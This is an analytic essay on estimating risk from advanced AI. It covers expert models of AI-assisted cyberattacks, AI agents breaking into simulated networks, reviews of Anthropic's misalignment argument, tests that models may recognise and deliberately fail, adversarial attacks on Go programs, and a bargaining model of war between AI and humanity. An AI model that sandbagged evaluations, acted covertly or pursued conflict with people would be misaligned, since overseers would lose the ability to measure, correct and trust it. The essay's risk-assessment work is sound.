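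In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage, and an AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks raised it further. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the nine models. In the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues suspect the fall is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates and so left out some of the very costly cases. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage, but they consider the models useful for comparing risks.

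The models also assume that each stage either succeeds or fails, so they leave out partial success. An attacker might get in but leave a trace that makes the company more likely to notice later, which lowers the chance of success at later stages. Or an attacker might steal only half of the files, which reduces the damage.

Anchoring is harder to detect. To check the estimates for attacks without AI, Murray and colleagues showed each finished model to an expert and usually accepted any corrections. An expert who sees an estimate of 60% may correct it to 50%, but might have said 30% without seeing it. Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts build their own models before comparing them, which would cost more. The 25% figure that the pilot's experts received may have similarly anchored the group whose estimates never rose above 38%.

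The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, so a developer's safeguards would lower the risk below the estimates if they worked. The models leave out any new defences that companies might adopt in response.

This detail lets critics say which number they reject. Someone who thinks the total is too high can point to the stage where they think the experts were too pessimistic, and others can look for evidence about that stage.

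### Attacks on simulated networks

An exercise on a simulated network needs less judgement, because evaluators can count how often the attack works. It also tests several stages together, so evaluators don't have to estimate each stage's chance of success and multiply the results.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the model became the first to complete an attack on the institute's simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at the attack, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI has since built harder ones in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

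The hardest is called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and that its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The models had to find one themselves, without human help.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run at 5 hours and 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50.

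The only defences were those AISI had set up beforehand. No security team was there to notice the intruder, cut off a machine or change a password. A set-up error also gave the model a head start, as Thesis9 notes, and AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The result therefore does not show that a customer could get the public version to do the same to a real company.

This result is still much stronger evidence than a score on competition tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for 12 successes out of 12 runs from about 76% to 100%, and it applies to that particular network without any guesswork. Applying the result to another network requires judgement. Suppose a hospital's network is much like Zero Energy but has a security team. If the official thinks the team would miss or fail to stop 20% of such attacks, the chance of success is about 15% to 20%. If the official thinks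 it would miss or fail to stop 60%, the chance is about 46% to 60%. The estimate therefore depends far more on the official's guess about the team than on the remaining uncertainty about the model.

The low cost also matters, though in SaferAI's formula it affects the number of attempts rather than the chance of success. If an attack has only a 5% chance against any one company, and the results are independent, an attacker who tries 50 companies has a 92% chance of getting into at least one. At $50 per attempt, the computing would cost $2,500. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

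Epoch AI used a wider range of evidence to judge Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026. It treated finding software flaws and exploiting known flaws as separate abilities, both of which an attacker needs.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one scale of ability to exploit flaws. On that scale, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that some sceptics had thought the two models equally good because some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and several of the tests were too easy to separate the models.

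The most striking evidence of the model's ability to find flaws came from outside the benchmarks. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

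The developers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had reportedly already searched it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI infers that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging how serious a flaw is. This one case can't confirm that inference, because curl may have had few flaws left for any model to find.

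If earlier models could already find flaws, exploiting them was probably the weaker stage. A large improvement at the weakest stage raises the chance that a whole attack succeeds the most, so Epoch AI's evidence gives reason for concern even though only one of the two abilities clearly jumped. The evidence does not provide a probability of success, because "seven months ahead of trend" describes a model's place on a scale, not what happens when someone uses it against a company.

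### From weak results to low risk

Conversely, if a model does badly enough on tests of dangerous abilities, developers conclude that it could not do much harm even if it tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument partly of this kind about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The possible attacker here is the model itself rather than a criminal who uses it. One main claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.

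In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

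These judgements are compatible, because the main reason for thinking the risk is low is that the models have limited capabilities, and that reason doesn't depend on the methods METR doubts. Once the models become more capable, that reason will disappear, and only those methods will remain for judging the risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who had only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

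When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the result is less reassuring if a model with that ability would often fail too. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and suppose a model without the ability always fails the test. A failure lowers the 20% to about 1% if a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, but only to about 11% if such a model would fail half the time.

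A capable model might fail a test because its budget or scaffold was inadequate, or because it recognised the test and held back. Evaluators have to rule out both explanations before they treat a failure as evidence that the model lacks the capability. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The failure also has to occur on a task that requires the ability in question. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on its industrial range in April, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and did not finish, so the test hardly measured its skill with industrial equipment. A later version completed the range within weeks, so anyone who had concluded from the April result that the model could not attack industrial systems would soon have been wrong.

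A few failed attempts do not rule out an occasional success. If a model fails ten times out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0% to about 28%. Ten failures may be reassuring if the model would get only one chance, but not if criminals can keep trying.

Failure on an easy test supports a stronger conclusion than failure on a hard one. A network without a security team is easier to attack than the same network with one, so a model that cannot take over the first would probably fail against the second. Exercises like AISI's are therefore better at showing that a model is not yet dangerous than at showing that it is. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are good evidence that, with the same set-up, it could not have taken over a similar network defended by a security team. They are weaker evidence that a criminal group using the model would fail, because a skilled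 person might get it past the point where it was stuck.

A sound conclusion can go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, so Sol's results would have been a poor guide to Astra's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks from AI that does AI research, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even for a few months ahead. A developer that relies on its models' limited capabilities therefore has to repeat the tests for each new model before anyone uses it for work in which it could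 cause serious harm.

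## Estimating the chance of winning against an opponent

Nobody responded to the AI's attacks in AISI's exercises, but an opponent in a conflict would. The chance of victory, *p*, is the probability that one side beats a given opponent, so it can change even if that side stays the same. If two armies buy the same improved AI system, neither necessarily becomes more likely to beat the other, even though the system scores higher on benchmarks.

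A chess player who solves 90% of the puzzles in a book might beat everyone at the local club and lose every game to a grandmaster. Nobody could predict either result from the puzzle score alone. Political scientists often treat power as relative to another party too. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter, starts from Robert Dahl's definition of power as A's ability to make B do something that B would not otherwise have done. On that definition, A's power can only be judged in relation to a particular B.

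### From strength to a probability

Economists use contest success functions to turn the strengths of two sides into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses the best-known one, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study competitions such as lobbying:

*p* = *a*ᵐ/(*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

Here *a* and *b* are the resources each side commits, and *m* controls how much a resource advantage matters. The table shows the stronger side's chance of winning.

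| Resources compared with the opponent's | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 52% | 55% | 71% |
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 times | 76% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Arm-wrestling has a high *m* because the stronger person nearly always wins, while a single hand of poker has a low one. Hirshleifer points out that as *m* grows without limit, the formula becomes the Lanchester equations, a First World War model of combat in which the force that is larger, after adjusting for fighting effectiveness, always wins.

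A benchmark doesn't measure *m*, which depends on the kind of conflict, and it doesn't supply *a* and *b* either. Suppose an AI gets 80% on a test and its opponent gets 40%. The AI gets twice as many items right, makes a third as many mistakes, and has six times the odds of getting an item right (4 to 1 against 2 to 3). With *m* = 1, these three comparisons give the AI a 67%, 75% or 86% chance of winning, and the test provides no basis for choosing between them.

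Researchers can estimate *m* if they have the results of many similar contests. The formula implies that:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *m* × log(*a*/*b*)

If sides with twice their opponents' resources win 80% of the time, *m* is log 4 divided by log 2, which is 2. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that four kinds of theoretical argument for contest functions can all lead to Tullock's formula. That is a good reason to take the formula's shape seriously, but estimating *m* for a real conflict still requires data.

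Even the shape is open to dispute. In Tullock's formula, a side that commits nothing is certain to lose everything, however little its opponent commits. Hirshleifer objects that a country that surrenders usually keeps something, because finding and taking all the spoils is costly for the victor. He proposes a formula based on the difference between the two sides' resources:

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*k*(*b* − *a*)))

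With *k* = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer plots, his formula gives a side with 200 units against 100 a 98% chance of winning, and a side with 20 units against 10 a 60% chance. Tullock's formula gives the same chance in both contests, because the ratio is 2 to 1 in each. Hirshleifer expects a formula based on the ratio to suit an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and weapons never lose effectiveness, and one based on the difference to suit wars with places to hide, poor information and tired victors. Most real wars are more like the second kind.

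### Elo ratings

In chess, scores do give usable probabilities. The Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is:

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. A draw counts as half a win, so 76% could mean 62 wins, 28 draws and 10 losses in 100 games. Hirshleifer's difference formula uses the same curve, and so does item response theory, with the item's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating.

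After each game, the rating system compares a player's result with the expected score and adjusts the player's rating by the difference, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 20, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. A player whose rating is too high will do worse than expected, and the rating will fall until the expected scores match the player's results.

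This works because chess players play many games and the rules stay the same, so old results remain relevant to the next game. Players also share a pool of opponents. If Ana is rated 200 points above Ben, and Ben is rated 200 points above Carl, the formula gives Ana an expected score of 91% against Carl even if they have never met. If Carl had played only in a club whose members never faced outsiders, his rating would show how he compared with the other members but not how he would do against Ana.

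Wars provide very little of this information. Two countries may fight only once in a century, and by the next war their weapons, allies and aims will have changed.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

Elo ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If three programs always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, each beats one of the others and loses to the other. They end up with equal ratings, so the formula gives each program a 50% chance of winning every match, although every result is certain.

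Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such a cycle involving KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cites an argument that games like Go contain fewer cycles as the players get better, which gave researchers some reason to expect cycles to be rare among strong players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them.

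Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position, but it could not see the numbers inside the network. It started with random moves and practised against weaker versions of KataGo first. The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

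The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and captures the whole ring. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of games.

However, human amateurs beat the attacker. Its 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 600 points, which would put it far above the strongest Go program, but its losses to amateurs would put it below ordinary players. No single rating fits both results because the attacker is bad at Go in general but very good at exploiting one mistake.

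Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it without a computer's help to consistently beat several superhuman programs. An estimate based on KataGo's record against professionals would have put their chances close to zero.

The attackers could practise against an exact copy of their opponent, which is a large advantage that an army would lack. But anyone who can download or buy an AI system has that advantage over it. The attack also worked on other Go programs that they had never trained against, so an exact copy is not always necessary.

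### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by starting a small proportion of the program's practice games from positions typical of the ring attack. The retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained that attacker further against the retrained KataGo. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, and the extra training took 8% as much computing as the defence.

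Tseng and colleagues tried two defences. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness, but ring attacks beat that version as well. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against the versions with extra training. Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman when it searches about 64 positions per move, so all these results are against superhuman play.

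| Defended version | New attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's version, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Developer's version, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Developer's version, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
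| After nine rounds | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences helped somewhat, and KataGo was harder for attackers to beat with more training and when it searched more positions. But most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily learn to avoid. KataGo did not seem to learn the general pattern, even from many examples.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected Go programs to be unusually easy to defend. The programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well already requires resisting an opponent. If defending Go programs is this hard, defending AI systems that do less clearly defined work will probably be at least as hard.

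The nine-round version lost only a few per cent of its games against the attackers it had already trained against. A fixed test using those attackers would have given it a nearly perfect score, but a new attacker would then have beaten it most of the time. Anyone estimating *p* therefore has to state how much time, computing and access the opponent has for finding weaknesses. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026) reported a similar result for software. An AI attacker that could adapt won 115 of the 117 rounds in which an AI defender changed the code, though the rounds were not independent.

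An AI could also use this method against people. If it could study many examples of how a particular organisation responds to an attack, it might find a mistake the organisation makes every time, even if the AI were no better than the organisation's staff at anything else.

### Predicting disputes between countries

Researchers who study war usually measure a country's strength by counting its resources. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, the most common measure is the CINC score, which averages a country's shares of the world's military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. For example, a country with shares of 12%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 5% and 7% has a score of 0.09, or 9%.

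If its opponent scores 0.03, the first country has 75% of their combined total. Treating this capability ratio as a chance of winning means using Tullock's formula with *m* = 1.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. They found that it predicted outcomes barely better than random guessing.

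Carroll and Kenkel then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same data. They used each of the six components as a separate predictor instead of combining them first. According to the notes to their replication data, they filled in missing values several times, trained a set of machine-learning models on the completed datasets, and combined the models' predictions. The score estimates the probability that country A would win if it fought country B. They report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the ratio does.

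That improvement is over a ratio that predicts very little. If the ratio removed 1% of the error that comes from guessing, for example, a measure ten times better would still remove only 10%. The DOE score is a much better guide than the ratio, but it does not make the results of disputes easy to predict.

The better score uses the same resources as the ratio, so the comparison also doesn't show that resources are unimportant. The ratio gives steel the same weight as soldiers in every dispute, whereas machine learning can identify which components matter and in what combinations. A single total doesn't show which components matter, much as a benchmark average doesn't show how a system does on hard items.

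*The Balance of Power and War* partly defends the standard measure on the grounds that measures of power correlate strongly with one another, so the choice between them is unlikely to make a massive difference to most research. But when Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 studies that had used the standard measure to control for power, their score usually improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models. They also used their score to repeat another study, on how power affects the chance of conflict, and it led them to a different conclusion from the original study's.

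Governments also choose which disputes to enter, and this would make resources look less important than they are. A country that expects to lose badly will often give way before anyone threatens force, so the disputes that remain are more likely to be ones where the weaker side had some hidden advantage.

### Numbers, technology and the use of forces

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces matters more than most measures of power reflect. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises his survey of earlier theories, which explain victory by numbers, technology or force employment (tactics, doctrine, skill, experience, morale and leadership). Biddle found that international relations theorists mostly ignore force employment, and that people who build mathematical models of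 combat tend to hold it constant or leave it out because they think they cannot measure it.

Biddle was not satisfied with any of the three. He reports that nobody had found evidence for the popular rule that an attacker needs three times as many troops as a defender, and that nobody had confirmed the Lanchester equations. But predictions based on force employment also had a poor record, so a planner cannot expect better forecasts just by judging generals instead of counting tanks.

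People who prefer to count resources can reply that their formulas can include skill. Hirshleifer notes that each side's resources could be multiplied by a measure of effectiveness, so 100,000 soldiers who fight 1.5 times as well as their opponents would count as 150,000. He cites Trevor Dupuy's study of Second World War battles between Allied and German forces, in which the curves slightly missed the point predicted for equal numbers. Dupuy attributed this to the German army's greater effectiveness.

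Dupuy had the results of the battles, but a forecaster needs the multiplier before the fighting starts. The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, says his predictions and its own have been remarkably accurate. The institute is judging its own methods, but forecasts made in advance are the right kind of evidence because anyone can check them against what happened.

A benchmark score at best measures technology. Two armies could buy the same AI system and have very different chances of winning a war if one reorganised its planning around the system while the other used it to write reports.

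### No past wars to learn from

A method like Carroll and Kenkel's needs a long list of past disputes, with each side's resources and the outcome. Researchers have such data for disputes between countries going back to 1816, but they have no past conflicts between AI and humanity to draw on.

Researchers would not know what to measure, either. An AI has no population and may not own any steelworks. Its computing power, the number of copies it can run, its control of factories or weapons, and the people willing to help it might all matter, but nobody has data on outcomes to estimate how much each one does. A single conflict would add only one data point, which might soon be outdated because AI systems are improving so fast.

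Forecasters can use substitute evidence, such as wars in which one country has better AI, or simulated network exercises. But people still decide what each country in a war is fighting for, and nobody fights back in the simulated exercises. Forecasters who use either have to argue that these differences from the contest they are forecasting do not matter much, and others can reasonably disagree.

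### How much advantage would advanced AI give?

People who agree that AI would double an army's effective strength can still have very different estimates of its chance of winning. In Tullock's formula, that army would win 59% of the time if *m* is 0.5 and 97% of the time if *m* is 5. Much of the debate about AI in war is about the value of *m*, or about how quickly an opponent could catch up.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give the country that built it real military advantages, but thinks people easily overstate them. AGI usually means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. People who expect it to be decisive imagine a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy, surveillance that reveals the position of every nuclear weapon, or a system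 that outthinks human commanders.

Weisiger first argues that opponents in a war learn to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, even a perfect player wins only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. He adds that some of the most brilliant victories were gambles. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deception, and French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might choose the best gamble, but it could still lose.

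This argument is strongest when the two sides have equally good options. Unpredictability helps much less if one side has better options whatever the other does. People are also not very good at being random. Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated opponent could find, especially when it is new. The KataGo results support him, since a program can be far better than people on average and still lose to someone who knows its weakness.

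His second argument is about speed. An AGI could direct swarms of drones faster than any human staff, but in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Modern war also destroys equipment quickly, so an army with better AI would still depend on how fast its factories could replace its losses. This argument is persuasive for a long war between similar armies, but it would matter less if the side with AGI could win before its opponent could respond, which is the scenario that people who fear a decisive advantage have in mind.

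Weisiger considers cyberattacks the most plausible area for a large advantage. He still expects limits because countries keep some critical systems disconnected from other networks and Russia's cyberattacks have not disabled Ukrainian society. However, the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. AI systems have also become much better at attacking networks since Weisiger wrote in November 2025.

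He also argues that a country with nuclear weapons could deter an opponent with AGI, because a single missile that got through would cause intolerable damage. And winning battles does not guarantee a political result, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. These points are more about what a victory would achieve than who would win the fighting, so forecasters have to define victory. The chance of destroying an enemy's army may be high even when the chance of governing its territory is low.

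Most of these arguments are about wars between countries and apply less well to a conflict between AI and humanity. For example, an AI might have no cities to threaten with nuclear weapons, but it might depend on power stations and data centres that people control.

Other analysts doubt that the promised military revolution is close. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". It points out that as armed forces relied more on information systems, they had more trouble coordinating and became more frustrated in long wars. This is a useful warning about past forecasts, but it predates most of the recent progress in AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assumes that countries will adopt AI to make better decisions than their rivals. The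 open question, it says, is how the software will interact with the clash of human wills in strategy.

### Testing military AI

Better tests could settle some of this disagreement. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, argues that existing benchmarks provide little evidence of whether AI works in war. Tests like MMLU consist of fixed questions with clear answers, while commanders have to decide under pressure, with bad information, against an enemy trying to hide its intentions.

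Jensen and Atalan searched a large collection of research papers and found that studies of language-model benchmarks rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those were about text-based cyberattacks or biological threats. The search was simple and would miss any secret military tests, so the true amount of testing may be higher.

They suggest testing an AI system as an army would test a junior staff officer, by checking whether it understands what the commander wants and can cope with ambiguous orders. They would also measure whether it detects deception and changes its assessments when new intelligence arrives. They mainly recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do the same task with and without AI. They want evaluators to run such tests in realistic settings, including war games with several sides and unreliable communications.

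An uplift study could show that officers with AI plan an operation in half the time and make fewer mistakes. An army could use that result to decide whether the system is worth buying, but the system's effect on its chance of winning would depend on *m* and on what the enemy does with the same technology.

A war game comes closer to measuring the chance of winning, because it has an opponent and a result. If a team with AI wins 13 of 20 games against a similar team without it, the 95% Wilson interval for its chance of winning runs from about 43% to 82%. Because that interval includes 50%, 20 games are too few to show even that the AI helped. The interval also applies only to that game and those kinds of players. Evaluators would need many more games, with different scenarios. They should also give the opposing officers time between games to study the AI and look for a weakness like the one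 KataGo has with rings of stones.

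## Disagreement about the chance of victory as a cause of war

Two sides can study the same war games and still disagree about who would win a real war, and that disagreement can lead to war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so they could usually do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) examines why even rational leaders fail to do so. A later review, *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), describes uncertainty as one of the two major causes of costly conflict, the other being that the sides cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

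### The bargaining model

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the war destroys a share *d* of the prize, and the winner takes what is left. On average, fighting gives A *p*(1 − *d*) and B (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

A will therefore accept any peaceful division that gives it at least *p*(1 − *d*), and B will accept any that gives A at most 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range is the set of divisions between these limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, and its width is *d*. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, A needs at least 0.4 of the prize and B would let it have up to 0.6.

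A draft of Goldstein's paper gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is what B expects to get from fighting. The limit should be the most B would let A have. Using the draft's formula in this example would wrongly shrink the range to a single point.

Now suppose that A puts its own chance of winning at *p*ᴀ, while B puts A's chance at *p*ʙ. They cannot make a deal if the least A will accept is more than the most B will give:

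*p*ᴀ(1 − *d*) > 1 − (1 − *p*ʙ)(1 − *d*)

This simplifies to:

*p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ > *d*/(1 − *d*)

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, no deal is acceptable to both sides when their estimates of one side's chance of victory differ by more than 25 percentage points.

| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A will accept | Most B will give A | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
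| 70% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 70% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |
| 45% | 15% | 0.36 | 0.32 | No |
| 40% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.68 | Yes |

Political scientists call the situation in the second and third rows mutual optimism. It can occur even when one side expects to lose. With estimates of 45% and 15%, A thinks it will probably lose but still expects more from fighting than B is willing to offer. In the last row, each side underrates itself, which makes a deal easier.

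The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides can disagree about their chances of winning and still reach a deal. If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, a disagreement of 11 percentage points is enough to rule out a deal. If war would destroy three tenths, it takes a disagreement of 43 points. If war would destroy half, a deal is possible even when each side is certain of winning. These figures assume that the destruction matters equally to both sides. An AI that does not need farmland or drinking water might lose much less than people would, and it would then hold out for more.

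### Why Goldstein expects disagreement

Goldstein considers AI systems that have broadly human capabilities, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with people's. He leaves out systems vastly stronger than people, because a side that can win with almost no losses has little reason to bargain. The AIs would have to act together, but he thinks they could fight a civil war without a government of their own.

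He gives seven reasons why the odds would be unusually hard to estimate. Existing tests measure AI capabilities imprecisely, and their scores do not convert into chances of victory. The two sides might fight over information or control of parts of the internet, and there is little history of such wars. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI, which would also have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. No war between AIs and humans has ever happened. Developers do not write an AI's plans, and they have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. A system that is fairly predictable in tests may do something surprising in a new setting. AIs may also make decisions in nanoseconds, and it is hard to say how much that would help them.

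Goldstein notes that both sides might find the odds equally hard to judge and still agree on them, so he adds three reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may analyse evidence in different ways. People may be overconfident, because many doubt that an AI could ever be more than an obedient tool. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffing may have a larger effect when the other side is unsure of the truth. Goldstein makes the same central argument in the version that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2025.

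### From uncertainty to disagreement

In this model, uncertainty about the odds can lead to war only if the two sides make different mistakes in estimating them. Two sides that know nothing might both estimate a 50% chance of victory and divide the prize peacefully.

Suppose both sides' estimates of A's chance of winning are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve, and that war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The table shows how often A's estimate would exceed B's by more than 25 percentage points.

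| Standard deviation of each side's error | Errors unrelated | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | Errors with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 20 points | 19% | 11% | 0.3% |

If AI capabilities are harder to measure, war becomes much more likely when the two sides' errors are unrelated, but it makes little difference when both sides are wrong in nearly the same way. Several of Goldstein's seven reasons involve ignorance that both sides would share. For example, neither has seen a war between AIs and humans, and an AI may be no better than its developers at predicting what it will do in a new setting.

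Each side would probably know things the other does not. An AI might have practised attacks that no evaluator has seen, and a government might have a secret way to shut down data centres. Private knowledge of this kind makes the two sides' errors in estimating their chances of victory less alike.

Goldstein's point about different ways of analysing evidence is weaker than it seems, because the disagreement could go either way. If AIs and humans differ at random, they will underrate their own chances as often as they overrate them. Today's language models also learn largely from human writing, so they may pick up many human assumptions about war.

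Overconfidence makes war more likely. If people are certain they would win, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, an AI that gives itself more than a 25% chance of winning will reject any offer they are willing to make. Goldstein's examples of overconfidence are the Bay of Pigs invasion and possibly the American invasion of Iraq. But a list of wars is bound to include overconfident leaders and leave out disputes that timid leaders settled. People can also overrate an AI and offer it more than they need to. Weisiger thinks people easily overstate the military advantages of AGI.

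### What an opponent's willingness to fight reveals

Goldstein cites *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) for the point that a side that greatly overestimates its chances will expect more from war than its opponent would offer. But the paper's main result is an objection to this whole line of argument, because it shows that under certain conditions mutual optimism cannot lead rational sides to war.

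They illustrate it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to compare dice, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and both pay a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or pays anything.

Rational players never agree to play, however good their own roll is. A 4 beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two, so Alice might want to play with one. But Bob would reason the same way and refuse with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, her 4 can at best tie and she should refuse. Bob can work this out too, so he will also refuse with a 4, which means a 5 can at best tie as well. That leaves only the sixes, and two sixes tie, so both players would pay the fee for nothing.

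The general proof is short. Consider all the situations in which the two sides would fight. Averaged over those situations, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their chances of winning, *r*₁ and *r*₂ the shares they would get from a settlement, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ their costs of fighting. If fighting is worthwhile for each side whenever it chooses to fight, it must also be worthwhile on average:

*p*₁ ≥ *r*₁ + *c*₁ and *p*₂ ≥ *r*₂ + *c*₂

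The chances add up to 1, and so do the shares. Adding the two conditions therefore gives 1 ≥ 1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂, which is impossible if war costs anything.

The proof assumes that the two sides start from the same beliefs, so any later difference comes only from private information. It also assumes that both know when war is about to happen, that war happens only if both choose to fight, and that either can get a settlement instead. Fey and Ramsay chose these conditions to rule out other causes of war, not to describe every crisis realistically.

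The result holds even if leaders are irrational in some ways. They can ignore unwelcome news, or fail to infer anything from the absence of a warning, and still avoid war. But the result can fail if a leader rules out something that is true, as people would if they assumed that an AI could never beat them when it could.

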